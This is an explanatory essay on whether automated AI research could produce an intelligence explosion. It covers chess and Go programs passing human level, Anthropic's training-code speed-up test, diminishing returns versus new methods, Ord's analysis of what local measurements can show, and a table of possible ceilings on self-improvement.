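Machines surpassed the best human players at chess and Go years ago, so the two games can test whether progress stalls at that level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

The chess program Stockfish was already stronger than any person when Erdil and colleagues began their record of it in 2013, and doubling the computer's speed still added about 99 rating points. Gwern estimates that the program Komodo would score 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen, which implies a lead of about 480 points. If each doubling also adds 99 points at ratings down to Carlsen's, Komodo would have matched him on a computer about 28 times slower. That would put human level a few doublings below the programs of 2016.

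More computation alone did not achieve this. Genewein and colleagues note that exhaustive search becomes computationally impractical far below the level of today's best chess programs, so these programs depend on built-in assumptions about which moves are worth exploring. Such assumptions usually limit how good a system can eventually get at tasks in general.

The software estimates of r are also less limited to subhuman systems than step 1 suggests. No person can match a good program at chess, linear programming or Boolean satisfiability. The central estimates for these three fields run from 0.8 to 3.5, and those for image recognition and reinforcement learning fall within that range, so r was not consistently higher or lower where programs were far better than people. But the programmers were all human. These estimates can therefore show whether a program gets harder to improve once it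 outperforms people at its task, but not what happens when the programmer is better than people at improving programs.

AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player at Go without learning from human games, which is evidence that human examples need not set a limit. Genewein and colleagues describe how its successor, AlphaZero, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search explores where they lead, which produces better play than the network could alone. The network then trains on the search results, so it guides the next search better. The system's design stayed fixed throughout.

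They think language models could improve in a similar way, by spending extra computation on their answers and training the next model on the results. In Go, the rules determine who won. In fields without such a clear test, a system may be unable to tell which of its answers are better than the ones it learned from people.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's test of how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI system comes closest to measuring AI research ability on both sides of human level. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Claude's speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. A skilled person reaches 4 times in four to eight hours. In doublings of speed, that is 1.6 for the older model, 2 for the person and 5.7 for the newer model.

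Progress on this task did not stop at human level, but these two scores cannot show whether its pace changed as models passed that level. A model that cannot speed up the code at all scores 1, so the scale does not measure what models learned before they could help. The human score also depends on the time allowed. It reflects four to eight hours of work, and the same person would presumably get further in a month.

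Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. In METR's experiment, agents worked on training code that programmers had already competed to improve, and they soon ran out of easy gains. An AI system can find untapped gains far faster than people and still be no better than them once the easy ones are gone.

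In both tasks, a program can time every attempt, which is not possible for most research decisions. For decisions without a quick check, there is hardly any evidence from above human level, because AI systems have not clearly reached it. Claude's 64 per cent score in Anthropic's test of research judgement came from moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

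### Easy gains and new methods

Algorithms may get harder to improve as the easy gains run out, or easier if somebody finds a new method with easy gains of its own. The historical estimates of r average over periods of both kinds. Progress in image recognition, for example, includes years when people invented new kinds of network and years when they refined existing ones. Using these estimates to forecast therefore means assuming that new methods will keep arriving about as often, relative to routine work, as they did before.

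Anthropic expects AI to be best at the routine part of research. It writes that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Suppose each new method allows at most six doublings of efficiency, and people find one every six years. If AI did the routine work ten times as fast but new methods still arrived every six years, the six doublings would take about seven months, and progress would then stop for more than five years. The average pace would not change. If AI also found new methods ten times as often, progress would be ten times as fast.

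Nobody knows whether automated AI research is closer to a stall or a breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues say that researchers have widely observed diminishing returns when AI agents optimise algorithms on their own. But a narrow system optimising for benchmark scores might also find something like a far more efficient way of learning. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts close to impossible to predict. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, and the curve has not bent. This evidence does not cover capabilities it cannot measure.

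### What a local measurement can settle

Ord shows that even precise measurements of the exponents, made with AI systems doing all the research, could neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one also assumes that the same formula holds at every level.

The time a self-improvement loop needs to pass every finite level is the sum of the times it needs for each small gain. Researchers have measured only a finite range of levels, which adds a finite amount of time to the sum. Whether the sum is finite therefore depends on the infinitely many levels above that range.

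Suppose a loop starts at level 1 and improves at a speed, in points a year, equal to the square root of its level. It looks like a clear fizzle, because its growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year to about 3 per cent by level 1,000, which it reaches after 61 years. If the speed rises with the level to the power 1.5 from then on, the loop reaches a singularity 63 years later, and there is no sign of this in the first 61 years. Similarly, a loop that has accelerated at every level so far could begin to slow at the next.

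Human population growth is a real case of a pattern that held for most of human history and then failed within a generation. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive. If that had continued, the population would have become infinite in a finite time. Instead, the growth rate peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent, while the population has more than doubled, because people began to have fewer children.

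Ord still counts an elasticity above 1, measured over some range, as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against. He would also consider evidence such as whether the elasticity has been rising and how far the time per round could fall. His result matters less to anyone concerned with the next few years, because a measured exponent is much better evidence about the next doubling than about the twentieth, and a few fast doublings could be dangerous whatever happened afterward.

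### Kinds of ceiling

Any real loop will stop somewhere, and Ord lists six places where it might, most of them below the limits of intelligence itself. He observes that people who write about intelligence explosions sometimes assume the loop will stop only at those limits, and so picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

| What sets the ceiling | Why it might bind | What might raise it |
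|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner still needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and cannot predict some chaotic systems | Nothing |
| Energy and matter | The solar system has one star of the galaxy's 200 billion, and expansion beyond it is slow | Reaching other stars |
| The kind of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Another kind of computer |
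| The kind of algorithm | The best possible neural network may get far less out of the same computation than some other method would | Another way of learning |
| Training data | Much of what people know is hard to put into words | New observations |
| The first system | Its own flaws may stall the climb before any other limit is near | Starting again from a different design |

If the last four can bind, two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

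A ceiling on progress is hard to detect from far below it. Ord models a ceiling by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and grows until it cancels all further progress. For ordinary exponential growth, this gives the S-shaped logistic curve. The elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to the level reached is 1 far below the ceiling, 0.99 a hundredth of the way up, 0.89 a tenth of the way up, and zero at the halfway point. Estimates of the return to research currently differ by a factor of two or more, so nobody could detect a ceiling ten times above the present level from the growth curve alone.

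That leaves guesswork about how far away the ceiling is. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought use a range for AI software of a million to ten quadrillion times today's efficiency, or 20 to 53 doublings. In a reply to readers, one of the two explained that they interviewed people about how efficiency might improve beyond the level of the human brain, asked how big they guessed the gains would be, and had others review the answers. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should probably be much wider, with more weight on really dramatic explosions. A wider range would also put more weight on small gains. The Forethought paper mentions that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude, or about three doublings.

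The room left for improvement matters as much as the exponents do. Suppose a is 1 and p is 0.9, which puts the loop just above the threshold, and the first doubling takes a year. If there is room for three doublings, the last takes about ten and a half months, and software becomes eight times as efficient in a little under three years. If there is room for 53 doublings, the last takes about ten days.
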